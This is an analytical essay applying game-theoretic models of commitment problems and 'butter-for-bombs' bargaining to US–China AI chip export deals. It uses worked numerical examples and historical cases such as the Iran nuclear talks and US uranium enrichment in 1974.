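With the steeper decline, both sides would still be better off avoiding a fight. The two periods together are worth 2, and fighting destroys 0.2 of that. If the supplier got 1.75 and the rival 0.25, both would do better than by fighting. But the supplier can get at most 1 in the first period, so it would need at least 0.75 in the second. By then the rival could get 0.6 by fighting, so it would never let the supplier keep more than 0.4. The rival therefore can't be trusted to carry out the deal.

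#### Who sets the later terms

A result below 1 means that some deal could work, but the two sides may still fail to reach it. With strengths of 0.7 and 0.4, the rival's best credible offer is worth 1.5 to the supplier. That total includes 0.5 in the second period, the top of the later range. If the rival sets the terms by then, as the rising state does in Fearon's model, the supplier will get only 0.3 in that period. Even if the supplier gets all of today's prize, its total will then be 1.3, the same as it would get by fighting.

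*Negotiating Power* (Chadefaux 2009) gives an example in which the declining side prefers to fight even if the rising side gives up everything now. The declining side's strength falls from two-thirds to a quarter, war reduces its payoff by 0.2, and it weights the second period at 0.9. Fighting at once is worth about 1.07 to it. The rising side makes all the offers, so it will concede only 0.05 in the second period, which is worth 0.045 today. Added to the 1 that the declining side would get now, that makes peace worth at most 1.045.

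In an AI compute deal, the supplier would judge today's terms partly by who is likely to control a later renegotiation. Even a deal that sets out the later terms in detail is worth little if the rival can reopen it whenever it likes.

#### How fast the supplier's strength falls

Two periods also make a deal look easier than it may be. The rival can hand over only one period's prize before it grows stronger, while a successful lock-in could pay off for decades. Fearon's model has no final period, and it uses a *discount factor*, written δ, for the weight between 0 and 1 that a side gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. If the rising side's strength goes from *p*₁ to *p*₂, and war would cost the declining side *c*, war follows when

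δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

In the chip example, the rival's strength rises from 0.3 to 0.6. With δ at 0.9, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.01*c*. To prevent a fight, *c* would have to be at least 24, but the whole stream of prizes is worth only 10. There is therefore no room for a deal when a single fight can settle matters forever, even though the same shift in strength leaves room for one over two periods.

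In this calculation, the supplier's strength falls all at once. Powell shows that bargaining between patient sides must break down if strength shifts within one period by more than fighting would destroy per period. If fighting destroys 0.2 of the prize each year, a sudden fall of 0.3 is enough to cause this. But if the same fall is spread over five years, the supplier's strength drops by only 0.06 a year, and the rival can compensate the supplier each year without making promises it will want to break.

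The speed of China's progress may therefore matter more than how far it eventually gets. Steady growth in Huawei's output would allow a series of modest bargains, while a sudden breakthrough in high-bandwidth memory is closer to the kind of change that makes bargaining fail.

Powell himself doubted that ordinary differences in economic growth shift military power quickly enough to cause war in this way, though he thought it very hard to choose realistic numbers for such simple models. He found the mechanism more plausible in legislatures, where one election can turn a minority party into the majority.

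A chip industry, however, results from deliberate investment. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro's summary of his work with Alexandre Debs, attributes most large and rapid shifts in power to states' own military investments. If the other side could see such an investment, it would threaten war and deter the investor, so war requires some uncertainty about what the investor is doing. Much of China's chip programme is visible, and American threats haven't stopped it, perhaps because Beijing expects controls to tighten anyway. But some important parts are hidden, such as the source of Huawei's high-bandwidth memory.

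### What fighting means in the chip dispute

For a chip supplier, fighting means cutting off the rival severely enough to lock in the supplier's advantage. The ban would probably have to cover chips, rented computing power, manufacturing machines, components and repairs, and the supplier's allies would have to enforce it too. Milder controls hurt the rival for a while but let its industry catch up.

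It is uncertain whether any controls can do this. Even in the ten-year scenario, they only delay China's self-sufficiency. A delay might still be enough if the leading country gained a lasting advantage from advanced AI in the meantime. Otherwise, the supplier would suffer heavy losses from the controls and still face a self-sufficient rival.

The original example can also cover controls that partly succeed. Suppose harsh controls reduce the supplier's payoff by 0.1 once and leave it with a later strength of *L*. Over the two periods it gets 0.7 + *L* − 0.1, or 0.6 + *L*. Separate deals would give it 1.1, so the controls are better only if *L* is above 0.5. If they raised its later strength from 0.4 to 0.45, the supplier would do better to bargain. If they raised it to 0.6, the supplier would get 1.2 and have a strong case for making the rival pay. Which side pays therefore depends largely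 on how much strength harsh controls would preserve.

Party politics is a closer comparison than war. Powell discusses Rui de Figueiredo's work on parties that expect to lose power. Such a party may protect its policies with rigid procedures that its successors can't easily undo, even though the rigidity makes the policies work less well. The chip-export bills before Congress could have a similar effect. A ban written into law would be harder for a later president to trade away, but it would stop the current president from offering those chips in a deal.

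A declining side might also fight because holding its position is expensive. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Chip controls cost far less than a nuclear deterrent, but they still mean losing sales and chasing smugglers every year. A government tired of this might prefer one decisive attempt to cripple the rival's industry, or a deal.

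All the calculations so far treat each country as a single decision-maker. In another of Powell's models, the faction in power may choose a fight that is bad for its country if winning helps it stay in office. An American president who gains votes by being tough on China, or a Chinese leader who gains support by standing up to Washington, might reject a deal that would benefit both countries.

Fighting could also mean an actual war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to the post, there is a significant risk that a state that expects to fall behind will attack first. The losses from a war would be far greater than 0.1, and large losses make a deal easier to find. But a state that expected to lose nearly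 everything by falling behind might accept them.

### Bargaining away future strength

In these arguments, nobody can trust the rival's promises because it is growing stronger. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising side doesn't give up some of that future strength. In his model, two states negotiate over a prize and over the resources that determine who would win a war. If they can trade these resources freely, they never fight, however fast power would otherwise shift. A state that has given up some of its resources has less to gain from breaking its word later, so others can trust its promises.

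Slowing the rival's chip programme would repair the flat deal at 0.55. The rival leaves that deal because it can get 0.5 outside and only 0.45 inside. If it slows its programme enough to leave the supplier's later strength at 0.45 instead of 0.4, it would get 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 by leaving, no more than it gets by staying. A modest slowdown is therefore enough to remove the rival's reason to leave, and a slightly larger one would add some margin for error. The rival would want compensation for slowing down, and it could demand a lot.

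Chadefaux gives several historical examples. In the 1760s, the French minister Choiseul limited his navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. After Russia's victories over the Ottoman Empire in 1769, Austria feared for its eastern border, and the partition of Poland gave it land in compensation. The United States was on course to overtake the British fleet when, at the Washington naval conference of 1922, it agreed to limits that involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than it looks, because states often hold back without signing anything. He may be right, but unspoken restraint is very hard to tell apart from a lack of money or interest.

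A chip industry is harder to bargain over than a fleet, for several reasons that Chadefaux raises about power in general:

- **Knowledge.** A country can scrap ships, but its engineers can't unlearn how to make chips. Chadefaux replies that knowledge matters mostly in combination with material things, so a country can still weaken itself by giving up equipment. This applies to chips too, since engineers need factories. But a country that has closed a production line can reopen it much faster than it built the original.
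- **Ordinary uses.** The same chips that strengthen the rival also run its hospitals, banks and factories. Chadefaux notes that China might refuse to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours, and Beijing could say the same about its chips.
- **Other countries.** Chadefaux's dissertation adds that some weapons limits affect only certain opponents. If Iran gives up long-range missiles, for instance, it is no weaker against the countries next door. A China with fewer chips would be weaker against everyone.

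Unequal patience can also prevent a bargain. Chadefaux finds that when the goods in dispute are also sources of power, war can occur if the rising side cares much less about the future than the declining side does, because the rising side then refuses to give up anything today for peace tomorrow. He supposes that autocratic leaders are usually more patient than democratic ones, but warns that patience can't be observed directly. If he is right, this danger is smaller in the chip dispute, where the rising side, China, is the autocracy. But a patient China would also see less benefit in trading later freedom for early chips, which was the main attraction of the flat deal.

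#### When the concession itself strengthens the rival

The supplier would be offering goods that make the rival stronger. Fearon describes a similar problem between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939. Stalin wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more. The refusal led to a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

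Such concessions don't always lead to war. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that the two sides can keep adjusting the terms without a fight if each concession shifts power only slightly. War becomes a danger when one concession causes a sudden jump in strength, as when a country gives up a mountain pass. In Powell's own version of the model, only a fairly large jump causes a war. Chadefaux's dissertation likewise finds that frequent renegotiation can keep the peace in such cases by breaking a large concession into small ones.

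Selling chips in quarterly batches looks more like a series of small concessions. Selling an advanced lithography machine, or the know-how to make high-bandwidth memory, looks more like giving up the pass. Suppose the supplier makes its early concession of 0.15 by selling machines, which reduces its later strength from 0.4 to 0.3. If the rival then reopens the deal and they settle at the new midpoint, the supplier gets 0.55 + 0.3 = 0.85 in total. It would have got 0.95 if its concession had left the balance of strength unchanged, and 1.1 if it had made no early concession.

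### What happened to the terms offered to Iran

The case for settling early depends on later terms being worse. The talks on Iran's nuclear programme between 2003 and 2015 are a rough test of this. They were about enrichment, which uses fast-spinning machines called centrifuges to increase the share of uranium atoms that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The same machines can make fuel for a power station or, if they run for longer, material for a bomb, so the number of centrifuges is a rough guide to how quickly a country could build a weapon. Iran was the rising side, and Western governments wanted to limit its enrichment capacity.

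Early in the talks Iran had little to give up, and it had suspended enrichment while it negotiated with France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The Arms Control Association's *Official Proposals on the Iranian Nuclear Issue, 2003-2013* lists several Iranian proposals from 2003 to 2005 that would initially have limited work at the main nuclear sites and made it more transparent. Common Dreams' *US Rejected 2005 Iranian Offer Ensuring No Nuclear Weapons* (2012) describes a further plan, which the Iranian negotiator Hossein Mousavian suggested to his German counterpart in 2005. Under this plan, Iran would eventually have run about 3,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant and exported all the uranium they enriched.

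In August 2005 the Europeans offered Iran political and economic incentives to give up enrichment entirely (PBS 2005). Iran rejected the offer and ended its suspension, according to the Arms Control Association. Talks continued on and off for years. When Mousavian (2012) reviewed their history in *The Iranian Nuclear Dispute*, negotiators had recently met again after a break of more than a year.

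By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, agreed in July 2015, reduced that to 6,104 and allowed 5,060 of them to enrich uranium for ten years. The governments that had insisted on zero in 2005 accepted about 70% more working centrifuges than Mousavian had proposed.

By this measure, waiting brought worse terms, but the comparison has weaknesses. Mousavian's plan is known from his own recollection, and Iran's leaders had not approved it, so the Europeans may never have had the chance to accept it. The limit might also have been temporary, like those in Iran's official proposals. Both deals also covered more than centrifuges. The 2015 agreement capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms and gave inspectors extensive access, while Mousavian's plan would have sent all the enriched uranium abroad. A government that cared mainly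 about inspections might reasonably prefer the later deal.

Sanctions make the comparison even harder. The UN Security Council began imposing them in 2006, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012. Iran gained strength by building centrifuges, but the sanctions made going without a deal more damaging to it. The limits agreed in 2015 reflect both changes. Without sanctions, Iran might have kept far more than 5,060 working centrifuges, in which case the simple comparison understates the damage done by waiting. But Western governments built much of this pressure during the delay, and it probably helped them get the stricter inspections. Iran also had a new president by then, Hassan Rouhani. Three days after his inauguration in August 2013, he said that Tehran was ready for serious negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Solving the Iranian Nuclear Puzzle*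 (2013).

A chip supplier could likewise find new ways to pressure its rival while the rival builds factories. The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power is one attempt. If such measures work, the supplier's bargaining position may stay strong for longer than one would expect from a forecast of the rival's chip production.

The Iranian case gives no direct evidence on whether an early deal would have lasted. If Iran had run 3,000 centrifuges from about 2006, its engineers would have gained years of experience by 2010, and its leaders might then have seen as much to gain from expanding the plant as the rival sees in leaving the flat deal. Exporting the enriched uranium would have kept the material for a bomb out of the country only as long as Iran chose to keep exporting it.

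## Setting the price of an offer that slows the rival's own chip programme

In the two-period bargain, the supplier's strength fell to 0.4 whatever the supplier did. But in practice the rival decides how hard to push its chip programme, and a good enough offer might persuade it to slow down. The supplier then needs to know the smallest offer the rival would accept, and whether the slowdown is worth that much to the supplier. Political scientists have studied this problem for nuclear weapons, which are also expensive to develop and make their owner harder to pressure.

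### Paying a state not to build

Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, models two states that divide a prize again and again, with no final period. One of them can pay to build nuclear weapons, which would let it demand a larger share. The other can offer concessions or start a preventive war to stop the programme. The model has three outcomes:

- If the threat of preventive war is believable, the rising state doesn't build, and it gets no concessions.
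- If weapons would cost more than they would bring in, the rising state doesn't build either, and again gets nothing.
- Otherwise the rising state would build if it got nothing. The other state immediately offers concessions that match the value of the programme, and the rising state accepts.

In *Bargaining over the Bomb*, Spaniel recalls watching President Obama urge Iran to trade its nuclear programme for concessions. Spaniel set out to prove that such diplomacy could not work, but reached a different conclusion.

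Spaniel argues that the rising state doesn't take the concessions and build anyway because weapons use up resources that the two states could have divided between them. With a deal, the rising state gets almost as much as weapons would have won it, without the expense of building them, and the other state gives up less than it would have to give an armed opponent. If the concessions stop, the rising state starts to build, so both states have a reason to continue the deal. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) points out that the concessions never end, because the rising state could start building in any period.

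A rising state can be better off when its weapons are more expensive to build. If they are too cheap, it can demand so much that the other state would rather attack than agree. Spaniel (2016), in *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, argues that international efforts to make nuclear weapons more expensive often benefit even the states that might build them.

If the rival believed the supplier's threat of a crippling cut-off, the counterpart of preventive war, the supplier might not have to offer anything in return for a slowdown. But China has kept building its own chip programme as the controls have tightened, so the threat has evidently not been enough, and the supplier has to consider what to offer.

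### What the rival would charge

Suppose the rival gets a share of 0.2 per period while it depends on imported chips and 0.5 once it is self-sufficient. These were the smallest shares it would accept in the two-period bargain. The supplier makes the offers and keeps the rest, which is 0.8 at first and 0.5 later. The chip programme costs the rival *K* = 1, paid upfront, and takes *T* periods to build. The discount factor δ is 0.9.

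The rival compares a steady share from the deal with the average it would get by building:

1. If it builds, it gets 0.2 for the first *T* periods and 0.5 in every later one. After discounting, the first *T* periods make up 1 − δ^*T* of the average and the later ones make up δ^*T*.
2. A single cost of *K* today is equivalent to paying (1 − δ)*K* in every period. With δ at 0.9, a cost of 1 is therefore equivalent to 0.1 per period.
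3. The rival holds off if the deal gives it a share of at least **0.2(1 − δ^*T*) + 0.5δ^*T* − (1 − δ)*K***.

For a build time of three periods, δ^*T* is 0.729, so the first term is 0.054 and the second is 0.365. Subtracting the cost of 0.1 gives a price of about 0.32. The table shows the price for three build times, and also for a rival that has already spent half or all of *K*, since money it can't recover no longer deters it from building.

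| Build time | Price if nothing is spent | Price if half is spent | Price if all is spent | Supplier's average if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 periods | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 1 period | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The offer has to be more generous the closer the rival is to making its own chips, which is the best argument in this model for making an offer early. The political scientists Bas and Coe, who tested their theory against past deals over nuclear programmes, also conclude that late deals have to be more generous than early ones.

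When three periods remain and nothing has been spent, a supplier that gives the rival a share of 0.32 keeps 0.68, compared with an average of 0.58 if the rival builds. The difference of 0.1 equals the cost the rival avoids by not building, and the supplier keeps all of it by offering the lowest share the rival will accept. Cutting that share back to 0.2 would save the supplier 0.12 per period, but the rival would then start to build, and the supplier's average would fall to 0.58.

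If the rival has already spent the full cost of building its own chips, the supplier has to offer it 0.42 and keeps 0.58, the same as it would get with no deal. A deal no longer saves the cost of building, which was the only saving the two could share. A higher offer would leave the supplier worse off than letting the rival finish.

A deal may also avoid the losses from failing to agree, which were 0.1 per side per period in the two-period example. If the two sides would otherwise fail to agree throughout the build time and settle afterwards, a deal would still avoid these losses even after the rival had paid for its whole programme. The saving would average 0.08 per period if the build time is five periods, but only 0.02 if it is one. This kind of saving is essential in Bas and Coe's theory, where two states can make a deal only if they would otherwise end up in a damaging conflict.

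The supplier does not need to pay the rival to hold back if the rival's chip programme is very expensive. With a build time of three periods, the rival would not build at all if the cost *K* were above about 2.2, because an extra 0.3 per period, starting three periods from now, would not cover it. A supplier that overestimates the rival's determination may therefore pay for restraint it would have got anyway.

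#### Why one large payment would not work

The supplier has to give the rival the extra benefit in every period. Suppose the build time is five periods, and the supplier hands over all the extra benefit at the start. The difference between 0.28 and 0.2 in every period, forever, is worth about 0.77 today, so the rival would get 0.97 in the first period and 0.2 in each period afterwards. It could take the 0.97 and start to build one period later. An early deal is valuable in this model, but providing all the extra benefit at the start gives the rival no reason to keep delaying its chip programme.

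The prices in the table also depend on the rival making no progress while it holds off, so that if it pauses with five periods of work left, it still has five left whenever it resumes. If its engineers keep learning during the pause, the remaining build time shortens and the price rises from 0.28 towards 0.37. The supplier would then have to raise its payments or accept that the rival will eventually build its own chips.

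### When the rival is about to lose its chance

Spaniel gives two main reasons why states build nuclear weapons even though a deal could leave both sides better off. The rising state may expect to lose the ability to build them, or the other state may be uncertain about the rising state's abilities or past work.

Suppose the rival can start its programme only in the present period, perhaps because the supplier's allies are about to stop selling it chip-making machines. Once that period has passed, the supplier has no reason to offer more than 0.2. Both sides know this, so the rival will count only what it gets today. With a build time of five periods, it would want 0.97 immediately, which the supplier could just about give. With a build time of three, it would want 1.39, which is more than the whole prize, so no deal is possible and the rival starts its programme.

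Spaniel (2019), in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, applies a version of this argument to the Soviet bomb of 1949. Just after the Second World War, the United States was too exhausted to threaten another war credibly. Moscow feared that the threat would become credible later and that the Soviet Union would then get no concessions for not building the bomb, so it built its weapons while it could.

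A chip supplier can cause the same problem by announcing future controls on chipmaking machines. Suppose the build time is five periods, and in each period there is a 10% chance that the supplier will end the deal and permanently block the rival's route back to chipmaking. The rival's price then rises from 0.28 to 0.35. If the rival could restart its programme as easily as before, the same 10% chance would not raise its price, because the rival would lose nothing by having waited.

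The supplier might therefore get a lower price by letting the rival keep its existing factories and engineers working. But working factories also shorten the rival's build time, which pushes the price back up. The deal would have to keep the rival able to resume its programme without letting it get much closer to finishing it.

### When the supplier cannot see the rival's progress

Suppose the build time is three periods and the supplier thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival has secretly spent half of *K*. An offer of 0.37 is certain to succeed and leaves the supplier 0.63. An offer of 0.32 succeeds only if the rival has spent nothing, but it gives the supplier 0.65 on average. The supplier therefore does better with the lower offer, despite the 30% chance that the rival will refuse it and keep building. This illustrates Spaniel's point that, under uncertainty, the best available offer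 may still fail.

The rival could also accept the deal and build in secret. With a payment of 0.32, it would collect 0.32 for three periods and then 0.5, for an average of 0.35 after paying for the programme, so it would cheat if it were sure it wouldn't be caught. A payment of 0.36 would make cheating unprofitable even without inspections, and would leave the supplier 0.64, more than the 0.58 it would average if the rival built. In this example, perfect inspections are worth about 0.04 per period to the supplier.

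In the chip dispute, a rival could make progress secretly, as Huawei's undisclosed memory supplier shows. New factories are easier to see, but a visit to a finished one may not reveal how many of its chips work.

### How much of the cost China has already paid

China's programme is somewhere between the first and third price columns. China has already paid to design several generations of Huawei chips and for the factories where SMIC makes them, and no deal can save that money. But it still lacks mass production of high-bandwidth memory and a substitute for ASML's most advanced machines, and these may be the most expensive parts of the programme.

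Even a self-sufficient rival has to keep spending to stay competitive, because each generation of chips needs new machines, designs and research. If this spending came to 0.05 in every period from now on, the prices would be the same as in the column where half of *K* is spent, even if the rival had already paid all the initial costs.

A deal would save China only the extra cost of relying on domestic chips, such as new factories and the additional chips and electricity needed to match better foreign products. China's $295 billion plan for AI data centres includes buildings, power and cooling that it would need even with imported chips, so not all of that sum counts as a saving.

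On this evidence, the supplier would probably gain little from a deal in which China stopped making the processors it already makes. It might gain more from one in which China delayed memory production or new lithography machines. Offering foreign memory in return would be a poor choice, because it would relieve Huawei's main shortage. The supplier could offer complete AI chips or cloud access instead. But China would be giving up the most valuable part of its programme, and the supplier would find it harder to inspect laboratories than to count factories.

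The largest unknown is how much China values self-sufficiency for its own sake. So far the model treats building chips only as a cost that the rival would be glad to avoid, but a government may also value a domestic industry for its jobs, its military use and its protection against future cut-offs. If these benefits are worth an extra 0.14 to the rival in each period after it becomes self-sufficient, then with three periods to go, the offer needed to slow its programme rises from 0.32 to 0.42. The supplier's gain then disappears, even though the rival has spent nothing. If Beijing sees its chip industry mainly as insurance against Washington, an offer large enough to stop it may not be worth making.

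### A seller who pays the buyer to wait

Oil exporters also face customers who can end their dependence by developing a substitute. *Strategic resource dependence* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2011) models a seller with a limited stock of a resource and a buyer who can switch to a substitute, but only after a delay while it builds the necessary equipment. In the model, the seller supplies more and more until the buyer decides to switch, whereas in the standard theory, which Harold Hotelling published in 1931, supply falls as the stock runs down.

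The buyer still needs the resource while it builds the substitute. Suppose building takes three years. If the buyer starts when the seller has 30 units left, it can use 10 a year during the transition. If it waits until 15 are left, it can use only 5. Each year of delay leaves less for the transition, so the seller has to offer the buyer more now to make waiting worthwhile. Supply therefore grows while the stock shrinks, and an observer who saw only the supply might think the resource was plentiful.

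The nuclear model leads to a similar schedule if the rival's build time shortens while it waits. In both cases the seller starts with modest payments and increases them, which is nearly the opposite of front-loading. But three differences between oil and chips limit the comparison.

Factories can make more chips every year, so selling a chip today doesn't leave fewer for the rival later, and Gerlagh and Liski's reason for increasing supply doesn't carry over directly. But the supplier's willingness to sell may run out. In *A theory of exhaustible-resource relationships with asymmetric information* (2014), Gerlagh and Liski study a seller who knows how much of a resource is left and a buyer who doesn't. The buyer accepts the risk of a sudden shortage only if prices are low beforehand, and it may switch to a substitute while much of the resource is still in the ground. Their example is Chile,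 which was the only supplier of natural nitrates for about four decades until the 1920s. After chemists learned to make a synthetic substitute, Chile lost the whole business and left much of its deposit unused. A chip buyer can't tell how long American politicians will keep approving sales, so it too may want better terms for staying dependent, or may switch early.

**Learning.** Chipmakers improve by making chips. *Strategic Resource Dependence and Adoption of a Substitute under Learning-by-Doing* (2013) adds this effect to Gerlagh and Liski's model by assuming that producers of alternative energy get better with practice, and reaches qualitatively different results. In one, the buyer cuts its own consumption to conserve the seller's oil. A rival that delays its chip programme also loses the practice it would have gained. It will want compensation for that loss, but the loss is also much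 of what the supplier wants from the deal.

**Security.** China may build its own chips even when imported ones are cheaper and better, because it worries about what a hostile supplier could do to it as well as about price. An oil importer, by contrast, may be content with whichever energy source is cheapest.

### Licensing to discourage research

Companies sometimes try to discourage competitors' research by sharing their own technology. Gallini (1984), in *Deterrence by market sharing*, describes an established firm that licenses its production method to a potential competitor. The competitor can then enter the market without developing its own method, which might have been better than the established firm's. The established firm gives up part of its market to avoid the risk of losing much more.

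As in Spaniel's model, the two sides share the money that the competitor doesn't spend. Gallini and Winter (1985), in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, list two gains from licensing, an end to wasteful research spending and the replacement of inefficient production methods. But they also find that the possibility of licensing encourages research in some markets with two firms. A rival could similarly respond to payments by speeding up its chip programme to make its threat to build more believable, then asking for a higher price.

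Licensing also differs from a chip deal in two ways that weaken the comparison. A licence gives the competitor the technology itself, but a chip supplier would be foolish to share the manufacturing methods that support its leverage, so it would have to sell finished chips or computing time. Courts can hold both firms to a licence, whereas no court could make the rival keep a promise not to build its own chips.

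### What happened when the United States stopped taking uranium orders

The United States once supplied most of its allies with enriched uranium, which, like chips, they could learn to make themselves. For years, the US government was the non-communist world's only supplier of uranium enrichment, according to *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (Montange, 1986). Most types of nuclear power station needed enriched uranium, and a typical reactor had to replace a third of its fuel about every 18 months.

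This gave Washington leverage against the spread of nuclear weapons. In late 1974, the State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* explained that customers had accepted safeguards and made promises about weapons in return for fuel. Their need to refuel helped enforce those terms, even at reactors that American companies had not built. A chip supplier has less control over hardware it has already delivered, since chips don't need refuelling. Cloud access is more like reactor fuel because the supplier can withdraw it.

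In the summer of 1974, the American government stopped accepting orders for uranium enrichment. Its three plants had contracts to fuel 323,000 megawatts of reactors, the most they could supply even after planned improvements, according to testimony published by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. The government wanted private companies to build the next plants, partly to avoid spending $7–9 billion itself by 1985. A group led by the engineering company Bechtel was considering a plant that would cost nearly $3 billion, but American power companies disliked the proposed terms, and foreign customers didn't want to commit first.

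Washington still made exceptions for political reasons. In June 1974, to honour presidential commitments, it signed provisional contracts to fuel one reactor in Egypt, one in Israel and two in Iran, according to GAO's *Allocation of Uranium Enrichment Services to Fuel Foreign and Domestic Nuclear Reactors*. The president assured other foreign customers that the United States would meet their future needs, but the State Department's report noted that they would clearly have preferred contracts. They were increasingly inclined to look for other suppliers or start their own enrichment programmes, and the report warned that lost business would be hard to win back. A White House memo in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library lists an early commitment to new plants among the president's aims, so that others would see the United States as a reliable supplier.

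Two European groups, Urenco and Eurodif, took much of the business. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands owned Urenco, which used centrifuges. Eurodif used an older method, gaseous diffusion. France owned more than half of it, and Spain, Italy, Belgium and Iran owned the rest. Montange writes that the United States forced foreign governments to develop competing plants by closing its order book.

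The dates don't fully support him. A minister's answer in Hansard (1974), the record of the British parliament, shows that by February 1974, months before the order book closed, the three Urenco governments had approached France about coordinating European plans to expand enrichment. Another answer in Hansard (1974), from July, mentions a resolution by European governments on building capacity within the European Community. Europe had its own reasons to want an enrichment industry. The American decision didn't start these projects, though it probably strengthened the case for them and made customers readier to commit.

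The shortage that Washington expected when it stopped taking orders never came. According to Montange, American forecasts of demand were about ten times too high. By 1985, the non-communist world could enrich nearly twice as much uranium as it needed, and the United States had about three-quarters of the surplus capacity. In 1984, the United States tried to win customers back by promising to charge no more than $135 per unit of enrichment work, but Urenco's cost was about $90. The European owners had already paid for their plants, so American supply was no longer worth much to them, as in the column of the table where the rival has spent everything.

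This is limited evidence about China, because Washington had run out of capacity rather than trying to pressure its customers, who were mostly allies that relied on it for defence. It also never offered to pay them to give up enrichment. But if a supply gap could push even allies towards alternatives, a rival that has experienced deliberate cut-offs has more reason to distrust a promise of future chips. Europe had a large advantage over China today because it already had working enrichment technology when American supply became uncertain.

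### Whether chip sales starve Chinese chipmakers of demand

Chip sales might slow China's programme even without any promise from Beijing. The Trump administration made this argument in December 2025, when it decided to allow sales of the H200. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains the administration's reasoning that when Chinese companies buy from Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers lose the revenue and customer feedback they need to improve. If that is right, the supplier would not have to offer anything in return for restraint.

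Phillips-Robins, then at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, doubted it would work. China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States restricted AI chip sales. Beijing had signalled that it would make companies keep using Huawei's products and allow imports only to fill the gaps. He cited a report that China's security ministry was considering asking buyers to explain why Huawei could not meet their needs.

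Imports can take sales from Chinese chipmakers only when imports and domestic output together exceed what Chinese buyers want. Suppose buyers want 200 units of computing power a year. If domestic firms can make 60, buyers could import up to 140 without leaving any domestic chips unsold. If domestic firms could make 180, importing 140 would leave buyers for only 60 of those domestic units, unless the government reserved customers for domestic firms. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so China is closer to the first situation.

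The argument about feedback is stronger. Huawei may learn less if the best Chinese laboratories train their models on Nvidia's chips, even if it still sells every chip it makes. Those laboratories find faults that ordinary users would miss, and their engineers write software that other customers can use. Imports could also lower Chinese chipmakers' prices and make investors less willing to fund new factories. Beijing can replace some of the lost money with subsidies. It can also order laboratories to use domestic chips, but it can't easily do so without slowing them down. If Nvidia's sales in China are large, Beijing might therefore have to choose between having better models now and improving its chip industry for the future.

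Sales big enough to slow China's chip programme would also give China enough computing power to remove much of the American lead. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year if Washington set no limit. This would cut the American advantage in installed computing power from more than tenfold to between 1.2 and 5 times. He thinks selling a couple of hundred thousand chips would preserve most of the advantage, and many of those would replace chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have smuggled or used abroad. But such a small number would hardly affect demand for Huawei's products.

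Phillips-Robins suggests combining chip sales with tighter limits on chipmaking machines, including a complete ban on selling China one older type of ASML lithography machine. This could lower the price of a deal. In the worked example, controls that lengthen the build time from three periods to five reduce the rival's price from 0.32 to 0.28. Controls make the rival's programme slower and more expensive once they are in force, but a rival that sees them coming has a reason to buy machines and build before they arrive. The ban would also need the agreement of the Dutch government, which may be reluctant to give up machine sales to China while Washington approves chip sales.

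## Predicting whether the rival will accept, wait or ask for more

A supplier that has worked out what to offer the rival for slowing its chip programme still has to guess how the rival will respond. The rival may accept and comply, take the chips while secretly continuing to develop its own, wait for a better offer, or demand one immediately. Its choice depends on how soon it expects to be self-sufficient, how patient it is, how badly it needs chips today, and how much it fears falling behind in AI in the meantime.

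### When each reply pays

The table shows the conditions that favour each reply.

| Reply | Build time | Patience | Value of chips today | Fear of falling behind in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept and comply | Long | Low | High | High, if the limits also apply to the supplier |
| Take the chips and keep building | Short, so a cut-off would soon stop hurting | High | High | High, if the limits apply only to the rival |
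| Wait | Short | High | Low | Low |
| Demand more | Fairly short | High | Moderate | Low |

The pricing example, in which a rival three periods from self-sufficiency would hold off for a share of 0.32, shows roughly how much each condition matters.

#### Accept and comply

The rival's patience has a large effect on the price. If its discount factor is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the price rises from 0.32 to 0.41, because the rival cares more about the years after self-sufficiency. With a discount factor of 0.8, the rival would not build its own chips even without a deal.

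The rival will accept less if it needs chips more. If it gets only 0.1 per period instead of 0.2 while it depends on imports, the least it will accept falls to 0.29. This effect is small because the shortage ends after three periods. Fear of falling behind in AI matters more because that damage could last. If three periods of shortage would reduce the rival's later share from 0.5 to 0.4, the least it will accept falls to 0.25.

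The rival's fear of falling behind helps the supplier only if the deal lets the rival keep up. Strict limits on AI training could leave the rival behind just as a chip shortage would, so it may insist that the supplier accept the same limits.

#### Take the chips and keep building

A rival that accepts 0.32 and builds in secret is better off even if inspectors catch it after one period and the supplier stops deliveries, because it has collected 0.32 instead of 0.2 for that period and its programme is on schedule. To prevent this, the supplier would have to offer 0.33 if inspectors detect cheating within one period, or 0.36 if they never detect it.

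A deal might also limit only AI training and let the rival make as many chips as it likes. The rival could then honour every term and still end its dependence on the supplier.

#### Wait

The lowest offer the rival will accept rises as it gets closer to making its own chips, but that alone gives it no reason to wait. Suppose it refuses today, pays for its whole programme, and accepts 0.47 per period two periods later, when it has one period of work left. After subtracting the cost of the programme, it averages 0.32 per period, the same as if it had accepted at the start. The higher offer just makes up for the money it spent and the two periods without a deal.

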